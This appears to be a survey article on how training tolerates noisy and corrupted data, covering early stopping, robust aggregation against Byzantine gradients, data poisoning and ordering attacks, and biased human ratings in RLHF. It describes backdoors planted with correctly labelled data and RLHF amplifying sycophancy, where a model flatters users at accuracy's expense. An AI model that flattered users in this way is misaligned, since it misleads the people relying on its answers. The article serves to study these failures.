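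The classifier can memorize labels here because the data has thousands of dimensions. The variation in each is small, but together it adds up to much more than the distance between the clouds. Each point then lies in a direction of its own, which the classifier can use to change its answer for that point. Deep networks are far more complicated, but Liu, Razavian and colleagues saw the same behaviour in one they trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels randomized. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and later memorized their wrong labels.

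They used the early phase to design a remedy, early-learning regularization. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and adds a term to the loss that rewards agreement with that average. For a mislabelled image, the average usually favours the true class, so the term counteracts the wrong label. For a correctly labelled image, the term keeps the gradient from fading. The table compares test accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy training and under this method. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

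| Share of labels randomized | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, regularized | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 91% | 59% | 74% |
| 40% | 82% | 89% | 48% | 68% |
| 60% | 74% | 86% | 37% | 59% |
| 80% | 54% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The differences between the columns show roughly how much accuracy ordinary training loses by memorizing errors it could have ignored. Rolnick and colleagues got better results at a similar noise level, but each of their images had several conflicting labels, which made it hard to memorize any single wrong one.

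Much of the damage may be confined to the end of the network. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) tested this by fitting simple classifiers to the features from each of four blocks in a trained network. In networks that had memorized wrong labels, only the last block's features had become less useful for a new task, except after training with 80 per cent uniform noise, which degraded the features from all four blocks.

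### What the theorems on early stopping guarantee

If a network learns patterns first and exceptions later, the obvious remedy is to stop in between. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this can work perfectly under the following assumptions:

- The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same correct label.
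- Each class is a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least δ apart.
- In every cluster, at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels are wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer, which must be wide enough for the number of clusters. Training changes only the weights leading into that layer, uses squared error, and computes each step from the whole training set instead of a mini-batch.

The network then learns to give the correct label to every input near a cluster centre, including the mislabelled training examples, in a number of steps that grows at most roughly in proportion to K. With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit is one in 36, or less than 3 per cent. Later work on symmetric noise improved on this guarantee.

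The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the wrong labels, as long as no cluster has too many of them. It therefore does not cover a cluster in which most labels are wrong, such as the cats photographed at night.

A second theorem explains why memorisation takes longer. For a network to give two inputs a small distance ε apart labels that differ by δ, its weights must move at least a distance of order δ/ε from their starting point. Fitting a mislabelled example that closely resembles correctly labelled ones therefore requires a large change in the weights, which takes many steps.

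In practice, early stopping can tolerate far more noise than the theorem guarantees. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with half the labels corrupted. When they stopped after a few passes, the network predicted the true labels of nearly all the training images. After 200 passes, it fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on test images.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that the proof covers only "lazy" training, in which the weights stay so close to their initial values that the network hardly learns new features. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network without that restriction. Each input has two parts: a signal that determines the correct label, and a random patch that is different for every training example. In the first stage of training, the network classifies all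 the training examples by their true labels. In the second, it uses the patches to fit some of the wrong labels.

They also proved that if 20 per cent of the labels in each class are flipped, the final network gets at least 10 per cent of test inputs wrong. However, the test inputs in this theorem contain noisy copies of patches from the training set, so patches the network has memorized can mislead it. Entirely new patches would not necessarily mislead it.

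### Choosing when to stop

None of these theorems gives the point at which the first phase ends in a particular training run. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to hold back part of the data as a validation set and measure performance on it after every pass. If performance does not improve for a fixed number of passes, known as the patience, the developer stops training and keeps the best version so far.

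Ideally, the validation labels are correct. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) use a clean validation set to find the best stopping point, then resume training on only the examples their method classifies as safe. But clean labels are expensive, and someone with many of them would have less need for the noisy ones.

Validation labels with symmetric errors also work. As with randomly flipped labels in two classes, such errors narrow the gap between the measured error rates of a better and a worse network but do not change their order. With ten classes and 36 per cent wrong labels, the gap shrinks by 40 per cent, so the validation set must be large enough to measure the smaller gap. The theory covers only symmetric errors, but Toner and Storkey found that validation sets with several less regular kinds of noise also worked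 well.

Holding out a validation set leaves fewer examples for training, which matters when data are scarce. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) instead track how many predictions on the training set change from one pass to the next. They observed that this number usually reaches a minimum just before the network starts to fit mislabelled examples heavily, so they stop training at that minimum.

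Early stopping helps little against consistent errors. Toner and Storkey give the example of someone who adds a small positive amount to the target values in both the training and validation sets. Learning the shift improves the model's validation score, so the score gives no reason to stop training. The model may also learn the shift early, since it is a pattern.

Rare but correct examples are a harder problem, because early in training they resemble errors. Suppose that 20 of 50,000 skin photographs show a rare cancer that looks much like a common mole. The gradients from the thousands of moles outweigh those from the 20 cancers, so the network first learns to call them all moles. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) groups atypical examples with mislabelled ones, as examples that a network cannot learn effectively early in training. To classify the cancers correctly, the network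 may have to train long enough that it also memorizes some wrong labels.

The validation score would probably not reveal this failure. A validation set of 10,000 such photographs would contain about four of the cancers, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by 0.04 percentage points. Memorizing wrong labels can lower it by several points, so a developer who follows the validation score would stop early and might never notice that the network cannot recognize the cancer. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes clusters of roughly equal size.

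### Random text and failed training runs

In experiments by Ru and colleagues, random tokens from the whole vocabulary did little harm to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. With a smaller set of tokens, Zhang, Garg and colleagues observed divergence, in which the loss rises and does not recover.

They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for less than one pass through the data. Because chance affects whether a run fails, they repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Without added noise, no run diverged.

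The type of noise strongly affected how often training diverged. In tests on models with 540 million parameters, where noise made up 55 per cent of all tokens, runs diverged more often when the random tokens came from a smaller set. The sets ranged from five tokens to the full vocabulary of 200,000. The choice of the five tokens made almost no difference. Inserting noise between real tokens was worse than overwriting real tokens with it. Noise from a small set is realistic, since web pages contain strings such as hash codes, which consist only of digits and a few letters.

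With the five-token noise, a 540-million-parameter model with ten layers diverged in none of 20 runs at 30 per cent noise and in all 20 at 70 per cent. Larger models diverged more easily, mainly because they had more layers; making models wider had much less effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs when only 5 per cent of the tokens were noise. The experiments on model size used a different learning-rate schedule, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but noise that a small model tolerates may still destabilise a deeper one.

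The failures involve attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, and very large scores make the model draw on only one token. Noise led to divergence in settings where the largest score passed about 1,800 early in training. When too high a learning rate caused the divergence, the threshold was about 4,000, so developers can use the scores to tell the two problems apart.

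QK-layernorm, a known technique that rescales the quantities used to compute each score, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70 per cent noise. Divergence therefore depends partly on model design. But among the runs that stayed stable without QK-layernorm, those with more noise still ended with a higher loss on clean text, and Zhang, Garg and colleagues recommend cleaning the data where possible. Their runs covered only about 5 billion tokens each, too few to show how often noise would disrupt a much longer run.

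### A synthetic stage before pretraining

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, tried to make the model itself more tolerant of noisy data. Before pretraining, they briefly trained it on artificial sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks, which generate tokens one at a time and carry information forward from earlier ones. These networks had random, untrained weights, so their output looks like noise but contains patterns over time.

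They then replaced a share of the sequences in web text with random tokens from the whole vocabulary and pretrained the model on the result. With 15 per cent noise, a 1-billion-parameter model that had first trained on 65 million artificial tokens reached the same final loss with 49 per cent fewer pretraining tokens. Counting the artificial tokens reduces the saving to about 45 per cent.

Not all of this saving comes from better tolerance of noise, because the artificial stage also helped when the text was clean. The results for a smaller model, with 160 million parameters, allow the two effects to be separated:

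| Share of random sequences | Final loss, ordinary | Final loss, with artificial stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 |

Going from clean text to 50 per cent noise raised the loss by 0.191 in ordinary training and by 0.158 after the artificial stage. The stage therefore removed about a sixth of the harm from noise, in addition to lowering the loss generally by 0.024.

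Most of that harm probably came from training on less real text, rather than from the noise itself. The random sequences replaced real ones, so a model with 50 per cent noise saw half as much real text. Guo and colleagues also trained the ordinary model at 50 per cent noise for twice as many steps, so that it saw as much real text as the clean run had in the original number. Its final loss was 3.656, only 0.029 above the clean result. Random sequences of this kind mainly waste computation, as the averaging view would predict.

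The remaining harm may come from attempts to predict the noise. Guo and colleagues measured the attention from random tokens to earlier random tokens. In ordinary training on noisy text, this attention increased over time, as if the noise contained something to learn. In models that had been through the artificial stage, it started higher but dropped below the ordinary level within 2,000 steps and stayed there. Artificial sequences that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples brought almost no benefit, so the benefit seems to come from training on longer patterns.

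## The case that a few bad examples can defeat an average

Random errors cancel in an average because there are many of them and they pull in different directions, but a single very large error has nothing to cancel it. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are wrong, has dealt with this weakness since the work of John Tukey and Peter Huber in the early 1960s. Its results show that a few bad examples can distort the result, at least for a plain average and errors of unlimited size. The field has also produced substitutes for the average that limit the damage but sometimes discard correct examples along with the bad ones.

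### The breakdown point

Huber's contamination model mixes clean data with a share ε from an arbitrary source. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses the harsher strong contamination model, in which an adversary inspects a clean sample and then replaces a share ε of it with any points it chooses. The adversary can therefore remove the most informative examples as well as add misleading ones.

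An estimator's breakdown point is the largest share of corrupted data it can tolerate before the corruption can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single outlier can shift a mean by any amount, as *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) points out, so the mean's breakdown point is zero.

The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, has a breakdown point of one half. The median of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 is 10. If the 9 and the 12 both become a million, the median is 11. It takes a third such change to make the median a million. No estimator that gives a single answer can have a higher breakdown point, because if half the readings lie near 0 and the other half near a million, nothing in the data indicates which half is clean.

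In SGD, the quantity to estimate is the average gradient. Suppose that 99 per cent of the examples have a gradient of +1 and 1 per cent have a gradient of −200. The average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

The step therefore goes the wrong way, although 99 in 100 examples push it the right way. With 1% of the examples corrupted, the bad gradients only have to be more than 99 times as large as the good ones to reverse the step. If one example in 10,000 were bad, its gradient would have to be more than 9,999 times as large.

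Random mini-batches do not remove the problem. With 32 examples per batch, about 72 per cent of batches contain no bad example and average +1. A batch with one bad example averages about −5.3. Most steps go the right way, but the wrong steps are long enough to more than undo them.

### One arbitrary contributor

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this result for training spread over many computers. Each computer, or worker, calculates a gradient from its own share of the data and sends it to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. Some workers may be "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a participant that can behave arbitrarily. The published version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biases in a worker's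 data as possible causes, in addition to malice.

Suppose the server multiplies each of the gradients V₁ to Vₙ by a fixed weight and adds the results, as in an ordinary or weighted average. The last worker can make the total equal any vector U by subtracting the weighted sum of the other gradients from U, dividing the result by its own weight λₙ, and sending that. The other contributions then cancel, leaving U. If nine of ten workers send +1, for example, the tenth can change the average to −1 by sending −19. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that no linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine worker, unless the server can identify that worker and set its weight to zero.

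The proof assumes that the attacker knows what all the other workers will send and can send a gradient of any size. If 9,999 honest workers each send a gradient of 1, the attacker must send −19,999 to reverse the average to −1. A server that rejected gradients larger than 100 in magnitude would block this attack, but its rule would no longer be a linear combination.

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum to replace averaging. If up to f of the n workers may be Byzantine, Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the one with the lowest score. It ignores distant gradients because two attackers working together could defeat a rule that chose the gradient closest to all the others. One would send an extreme gradient that drags the centre of the group away, and the other would send a gradient at the new centre.

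The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so ten workers can include at most three bad ones. It also requires the noise in the honest gradients to be much smaller than the length of the true gradient, which becomes harder to satisfy near an optimum, where the true gradient shrinks towards zero. Larger mini-batches on each worker reduce the noise. Krum also compares every pair of gradients, so the computation grows with the square of the number of workers. Because it selects a single gradient, it loses most of the benefit of averaging. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring gradients, and researchers still study it, for instance in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

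### Why bad examples are weaker than bad gradients

Someone who plants a false web page or a mislabelled photograph in a training set controls only that example. The developer's software calculates the gradient from it, so the loss and the model limit which gradients the attacker can produce.

With squared-error loss, the gradient grows with the size of the error, so one absurd reading can have an enormous effect. With cross-entropy loss, a label never contributes more than 1 to the gradient for any class score, but a wrong label can still outweigh a correct one by about 200 to 1. When a model gives the right class a probability of 99.5 per cent, a correct label contributes 0.005 towards raising that class's score, and a wrong label contributes 0.995 towards lowering it. If 1 per cent of the labels on similar inputs are wrong, the two effects balance once the probability has fallen to 99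 per cent, so the wrong labels reduce the model's confidence but its answer remains right.

Changing a label also gives an attacker little control over the gradient's direction. Liu, Sun and colleagues note that in a model with a single output, changing an example's label can lengthen, shorten or reverse its gradient but cannot otherwise change its direction. An attacker who can also choose the input has more freedom, though still far less than a Byzantine worker. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers within a fixed range, while a network's gradient has one component for each parameter, often millions of them.

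Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, proved how much these limits can help. The hinge loss is a loss for two-class problems that ignores examples the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin. For any other example, the length of the gradient is at most the length of the example's feature vector. Talwar assumed that examples have length at most 1 in d dimensions, that the gap between the classes is at least a constant divided by √d, and that each class forms one or a few roughly round clouds. Under these conditions, an adversary can flip the labels of a constant fraction of the examples with almost no effect on the trained classifier's accuracy.

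Examples in high-dimensional space mostly point in different directions, even if an adversary chooses which ones to mislabel. Their combined pull is roughly their number divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, 1,000 mislabelled examples pull about as hard as 10 aligned ones. An adversary who can also replace the inputs can align them, and the guarantee then covers only a share of bad examples proportional to the gap. Random label flips defeat a linear classifier on the four-example dataset, but that dataset falls outside Talwar's conditions because its gap is very small for a two-dimensional problem.

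Poisoned examples also do less harm than arbitrary gradients in experiments, but the damage can still be severe. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared the two on CIFAR-10, assuming a worst-case attacker who knew the model's parameters throughout training and could choose new bad contributions at every step. With 1 per cent arbitrary gradients, accuracy fell to chance under both plain SGD and Adam. When the attacker could supply only valid images with labels, the same proportion still made training diverge in three of four runs with plain SGD.

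Adam withstood the poisoned images much better. With 1 per cent poisoned images, the network's best accuracy on validation images fell only from 67.1 to about 66.3 per cent. With 20 per cent, it fell to between 61 and 63 per cent, and training took 17 to 34 passes to reach that accuracy instead of 4. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's rescaling of the average gradient, which prevents any one step from becoming extremely long. Someone who adds pages to the web cannot adapt them to each step of a training run, so this experiment gives an upper limit on what such an attacker could do. The amount of poison needed to change a language model has to be measured separately.

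In personalised federated learning, many users each train their own model while sharing some of what the models learn. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker in such a system can reproduce the effect of sending arbitrary gradients by poisoning data alone, provided that the system reliably learns from its users' data.

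### Correct data in a harmful order

SGD's tolerance of errors also depends on the order of the examples, because a mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient only if its examples are chosen at random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues examined what happens when someone with access to the training data pipeline controls the order but leaves every image and label unchanged.

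In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 90.5 per cent test accuracy with random ordering, but only 78 to 80 per cent when the attacker reordered the mini-batches without changing their contents. When the attacker also chose which examples shared a mini-batch, the best accuracy was 26 to 31 per cent. The network reached that accuracy in the first pass, before the attack began, and was close to chance for almost all of the remaining training, even though every example still appeared once per pass. Text was less vulnerable. In a news classification task, reordering the mini-batches made almost no difference, although most ways of regrouping the examples reduced accuracy substantially. Shumailov and colleagues also introduced backdoors, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, using only correctly labelled data.

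These results show that a clean dataset does not guarantee a sound average at each step. The parameters change after every mini-batch, so a run of unrepresentative batches can change the model in ways that later batches do not undo. The results do not make accidental errors more dangerous, since ordinary training shuffles its data.

### Medians, trimming and clipping

Robust aggregation replaces the average of the gradients with a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones. The table applies some common rules to the example where 99 per cent of gradients are +1 and 1 per cent are −200.

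| Rule | How it works | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds all gradients and divides by their number | −1.01 | No protection |
| Median | Takes the middle value | +1 | Ignores what a minority of examples would change |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest 2 per cent, then averages | +1 | Discards extreme correct gradients |
| Clipping | Shortens every gradient longer than 5 to length 5, then averages | +0.94 | Shortens large correct gradients too |

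Clipping has to happen on the individual gradients, before averaging. Developers of large networks commonly clip the average gradient of a mini-batch instead, to limit the length of each step. In this example, that would at best shorten a step that already goes in the wrong direction.

Using the median gradient instead of the average can stop training too early. Suppose a model already fits 90 of 100 examples perfectly, so that their gradients are zero, and the other ten each have a gradient of +1. The average gradient is 0.1, so training would continue, but the median is 0, so training would stop before the model learned the last ten.

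Robust rules are harder to design for models with many parameters. The simplest rule takes a separate median for each parameter, but Liu and colleagues point out that its error can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, a factor of 1,000 for a network with a million parameters. Statisticians have since found efficient methods without this factor. If the spread of the clean data is limited in every direction, the error of these methods is of order √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data. For a share of 1 per cent, √ε is 0.1. Liu and colleagues think the existing versions for general loss functions need too much memory for deep networks.

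Most robust rules also need the gradient of each example separately, which is slower because backpropagation, the usual algorithm for calculating gradients, is fastest when it processes a mini-batch as a whole. When only the labels can be wrong, Liu and colleagues avoid this slowdown by dropping the examples in each mini-batch whose predictions differ most from their labels, then averaging the gradients of the rest as usual. Their error guarantee is proportional to ε instead of √ε.

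Protection against arbitrary gradients may seem excessive when the real threat is bad data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that, in the worst case, it costs nothing in final accuracy. They considered n workers, of which f have entirely corrupted data, and a class of losses that rise steadily away from their minimum. Even if the corrupted workers follow the training procedure honestly, no gradient-based method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

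(f/n) × ζ²/μ

Here ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differ from one another, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises. A trimmed mean, combined with a running average of each worker's past gradients, keeps the error to this order even when corrupted workers send arbitrary gradients. Once half the workers are corrupted, the error can be arbitrarily large under either kind of attack.

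In this result, the unavoidable error also depends on whether the corruption is concentrated in a few workers or spread across all of them. If a share b/m of every worker's data is bad, the error is of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² is the variation between examples within a worker's data, and does not depend on how much the workers differ. So if hospitals with very different patients train a model together, corrupting all the records at a tenth of the hospitals can be worse than corrupting a tenth of the records at every hospital.

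### A fixed number of corruptions and a fixed share

A bound published in October 2026 describes how the harm from corrupted gradients changes as training gets longer. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, analyse SGD that clips each gradient and gradually lowers the learning rate. In a run of T steps, an adversary may replace up to q of the gradients with anything at all, after seeing the correct gradient for the current step but not later ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss at the end is at most

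1024 × L × R² × (ℓ + q)/T + 256 × σ × R × ((ℓ + q)/T)^((p − 1)/p)

where ℓ = log(8/δ). R is a known limit on the distance between the starting point and the optimum, L describes how sharply the loss curves, and σ is the size of the random noise in honest gradients. The number p, which is at most 2, describes how often that noise takes extreme values. For noise with a finite variance, p is 2, so the second term contains the square root of (ℓ + q)/T.

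The formula depends on the corruptions only through q/T, their share of all the steps. Both terms shrink to zero if q stays fixed while T grows, but the bound levels off if the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the steps. The table gives the square root in the second term for a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability.

| Steps | 100 corrupted gradients in total | 1 per cent of gradients corrupted |
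|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 |

Jiang and colleagues also proved that no method that learns from such gradients can avoid this levelling-off on every problem. For any such method, there is a problem on which an adversary with q corruptions causes, with probability at least one quarter, an error of the same order in q/T as clipping's. The proof uses problems in which only rare samples carry information about where the optimum is, so an adversary who overwrites those samples leaves the learner little of that information.

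Extreme values among the honest gradients make the lasting error larger. With 1 per cent of gradients corrupted, the factor in the second term levels off at 0.1 for p = 2 but at about 0.22 for p = 1.5. When large honest gradients are common, the clipping level has to be higher, which lets corrupted gradients have a larger effect.

The bound applies to convex losses, so it does not directly cover neural networks. It also requires the developer to know a limit on q in advance, because the clipping level and the learning rate depend on that limit. The constants of 1024 and 256 are too large for the formula to predict the error of an actual run, but the formula is useful for showing how the error depends on q and T.

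### Filtering by loss

A training method can avoid examples that the model currently fits badly, rather than limit large gradients. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Haddock, Ma and Rebrova, September 2026) analyses a method of this kind. At each step, the method draws a sample of examples, calculates their losses, keeps a fixed share with the lowest losses, and picks one of these at random for the update. Keeping the whole sample gives ordinary SGD, while keeping only the example with the lowest loss gives an earlier method that turns out to be too cautious.

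Haddock and colleagues tested these rules by fitting a cubic curve to 200 points, after adding large errors to 5 or 10 per cent of the values. Ordinary SGD produced a visibly distorted curve. Always choosing the example with the lowest loss stalled training almost immediately, because an example with almost no loss also has almost no gradient. Keeping the 95 or 90 per cent of examples with the lowest losses, to match the share of clean points, gave a curve close to the true one. When they varied the cut-off for corrupted shares of 10 to 40 per cent, the best value was always near the clean share. A developer would therefore need a reasonable estimate of how much of the data is bad.

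They proved that the method can reach the correct solution with no lasting error, even when a fixed share of the examples are bad. This is consistent with the lower bound for corrupted gradients because the proof makes a strong assumption, that one setting of the parameters fits every clean example perfectly. Near that solution, clean losses are close to zero, so a bad example gets past the filter only if its loss is also small. For the smooth losses in the theorem, a small loss means a small gradient. The theorem also requires a convex loss for each clean example and a sample large enough that the kept part and the rejected part each outnumber all the bad examples in the dataset.

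Smaller samples give a weaker guarantee, with a lasting error that depends on how often the method chooses a bad example. In the easiest case, every bad example has a higher loss than every clean one. If 90 per cent of the data are clean and the method keeps the 10 examples with the lowest losses from a sample of 20, the chance of choosing a bad example is at most 0.2 per cent. However, every update requires calculating 20 losses.

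### Ordinary-looking errors and extreme correct examples

All these rules rely on bad examples standing out, so a median protects well against enormous errors but very little against modest ones that all point the same way. In the earlier example, a fifth of the readings were 5 too high, which moved the mean from 10 to 11. The median of the same readings is about 10.9, which is hardly better. If those readings were a million too high instead, the mean would be about 200,010 and the median only about 11.6.

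*Fall of Empires* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can get Krum to choose a gradient that points the wrong way by keeping the malicious gradients small. Accidental errors can have a similar effect if they follow a pattern. When most of the cats photographed at night are mislabelled, a median or a loss filter favours the wrong labels.

Correct examples can also look like errors. Among the 50,000 skin photographs, the 20 rare cancers have some of the highest losses and largest gradients once the network has learned to classify everything as a mole. A rule that drops the most extreme 1 per cent at each step can discard up to 500 photographs, probably including all the cancers. Ordinary SGD would learn them if training continued long enough, but the filter can keep discarding them indefinitely because the network never fits them.

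Distributionally robust optimisation aims for good performance under the least favourable plausible mix of cases. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas point out that some versions give extreme examples more weight, which helps if those examples are rare patients but makes matters worse if they are typing errors.

It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether unusual examples are corrupt or accurate. Suppose nine hospitals report an average of 0 for some measurement and a tenth reports 10. If the tenth hospital's data are corrupt, the right average is 0. If its patients really are different, the right average over all ten hospitals is 1. The reports are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer for both and will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Farhadkhani and colleagues use a pair of indistinguishable cases like this to prove that some of the error is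 unavoidable. More records from the same ten hospitals would not help, but an independent check of the tenth hospital's records would.

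## The case that consistent errors are learned as if they were true

No rule for discarding outliers can remove an error that most of the data share. Training fits a model to some summary of the labels, such as their average, and errors in a consistent direction shift that summary. Critics of the view that errors average out apply this argument especially to human judgments of AI systems' answers, because people's mistakes tend to follow patterns and there is often no answer key.

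### What each loss recovers

Suppose five people guess that a 10-kilogram parcel weighs 10, 10, 11, 12 and 17 kilograms. What a model learns from these guesses depends on its loss function.

With squared error, training settles at the mean, 12. With absolute error, the loss is the distance between the model's answer and the guess. Each guess moves the answer toward itself by the same amount, however far away it is, so training settles at the median, 11. Cross-entropy treats each possible weight as a separate class, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels.

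| Loss | What minimises it | Result for the parcel | When it gives the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean of the labels | 12 | Errors average to zero |
| Absolute error | Median of the labels | 11 | Errors are as often too high as too low |
| Cross-entropy | Frequency of each label | 40% for 10; 20% each for 11, 12 and 17 | The top answer is right if the true label is the most common |

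A network trained with squared error learns the average label for each kind of input, which statisticians call the conditional mean. If f(x) is the true answer for an input x, and b(x) is the average error of its labels, the best prediction is f(x) + b(x). The labels alone do not show how much of that sum is error. Guesses of a parcel's weight that average 12 kilograms could come from a 12-kilogram parcel and an average error of zero, or from a 10-kilogram parcel and an average error of 2 kilograms.

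A model can learn an error only if the error correlates with something in the input. Suppose essays are assigned at random to two teachers, one who always marks a point too high and one who always marks a point too low. A model that sees only the essays learns the right marks. If the teachers' names appear on the essays, it can learn each teacher's habit. And if the lenient teacher marks all the history essays, the model learns to give history essays a point too many, even without the names.

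### When 60 per cent of raters prefer the wrong answer

Chatbot developers collect many of their labels by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A reward model learns to score answers so that the scores account for these choices, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

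probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A flatters the user and is wrong, B is right, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Cross-entropy is lowest when the formula gives 0.6, which requires

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model therefore ranks the wrong answer higher. The table gives the typical sampling error in that gap and the chance that a majority of the sampled raters choose the right answer.

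| Number of raters | Typical error in the gap of 0.41 | Chance that most choose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Practically zero |

With ten raters, luck sometimes puts the right answer ahead. Recruiting more raters from the same population removes that luck.

The next stage of training can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. Under exact optimisation, this stage multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(0.41/β). If the original model gave the flattering answer 10 per cent of the time, the trained one gives it 14 per cent of the time with β = 1, 87 per cent with β = 0.1 and 99.7 per cent with β = 0.05.

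*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this idealised case, with unlimited preference data and exact optimisation. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, can still increase, so the paper attributes the increase to the preferences themselves and not to a failure of reward modelling. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the condition, sycophancy grows at the start of optimisation if the original model's answers that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than its other answers. This can happen even if raters don't favour agreement on every question.

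### Biases in real reward models

The 60 per cent figure is invented, but real preference data contain similar tendencies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of many other biases in reward models, including biases towards overconfident answers, answers in a certain position and redundant whitespace. Longer answers win more often in preference datasets, and according to a study cited in the same paper, RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length.

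Some of these biases differ from human ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but at −0.12 with those of people. A model that reproduced its raters' judgments exactly would have matched the second figure. The paper traces the difference to artifacts in the training data. If good answers tend to be long because they contain more relevant detail, length predicts the raters' choices even when no rater cares about length. A reward model may then learn to reward padding, even if all the ratings were correct.

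Removing such a bias requires knowing how much of it is justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, but both made the reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on questions where people had preferred the longer answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extra training on answers altered to separate the features from quality had modest success, reducing the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9 per cent.

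### The dispute over human values

Yudkowsky claims that raters make regular errors, which a model then learns. This is item 20 in his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, which appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the same item, he claims that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

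He next contrasts values with beliefs. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong value can persist as long as it earns good ratings on the cases that come up in training. The contrast is less sharp for language models, because pretraining compares their predictions with text rather than with the world. Still, a false statement about arithmetic contradicts many true ones, while a habit of flattery may not conflict with any of the ratings.

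In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, the optimist Simplicia asks why biased ratings should reduce performance by more than a little when networks can learn to read digits from mostly noisy labels.

Part of the answer is that the right digit was always at least as common as any wrong one, and biased ratings can break that condition. Suppose raters compare a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions. On 950 questions, 10 per cent of them choose the wrong answer, and on the other 50, where the wrong answer is flattering, 60 per cent do. Overall, 12.5 per cent of their choices are wrong. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, a reward model with enough data would rank every pair correctly. Because the errors are concentrated, it gets the 50 flattering cases wrong, and more ratings will not help.

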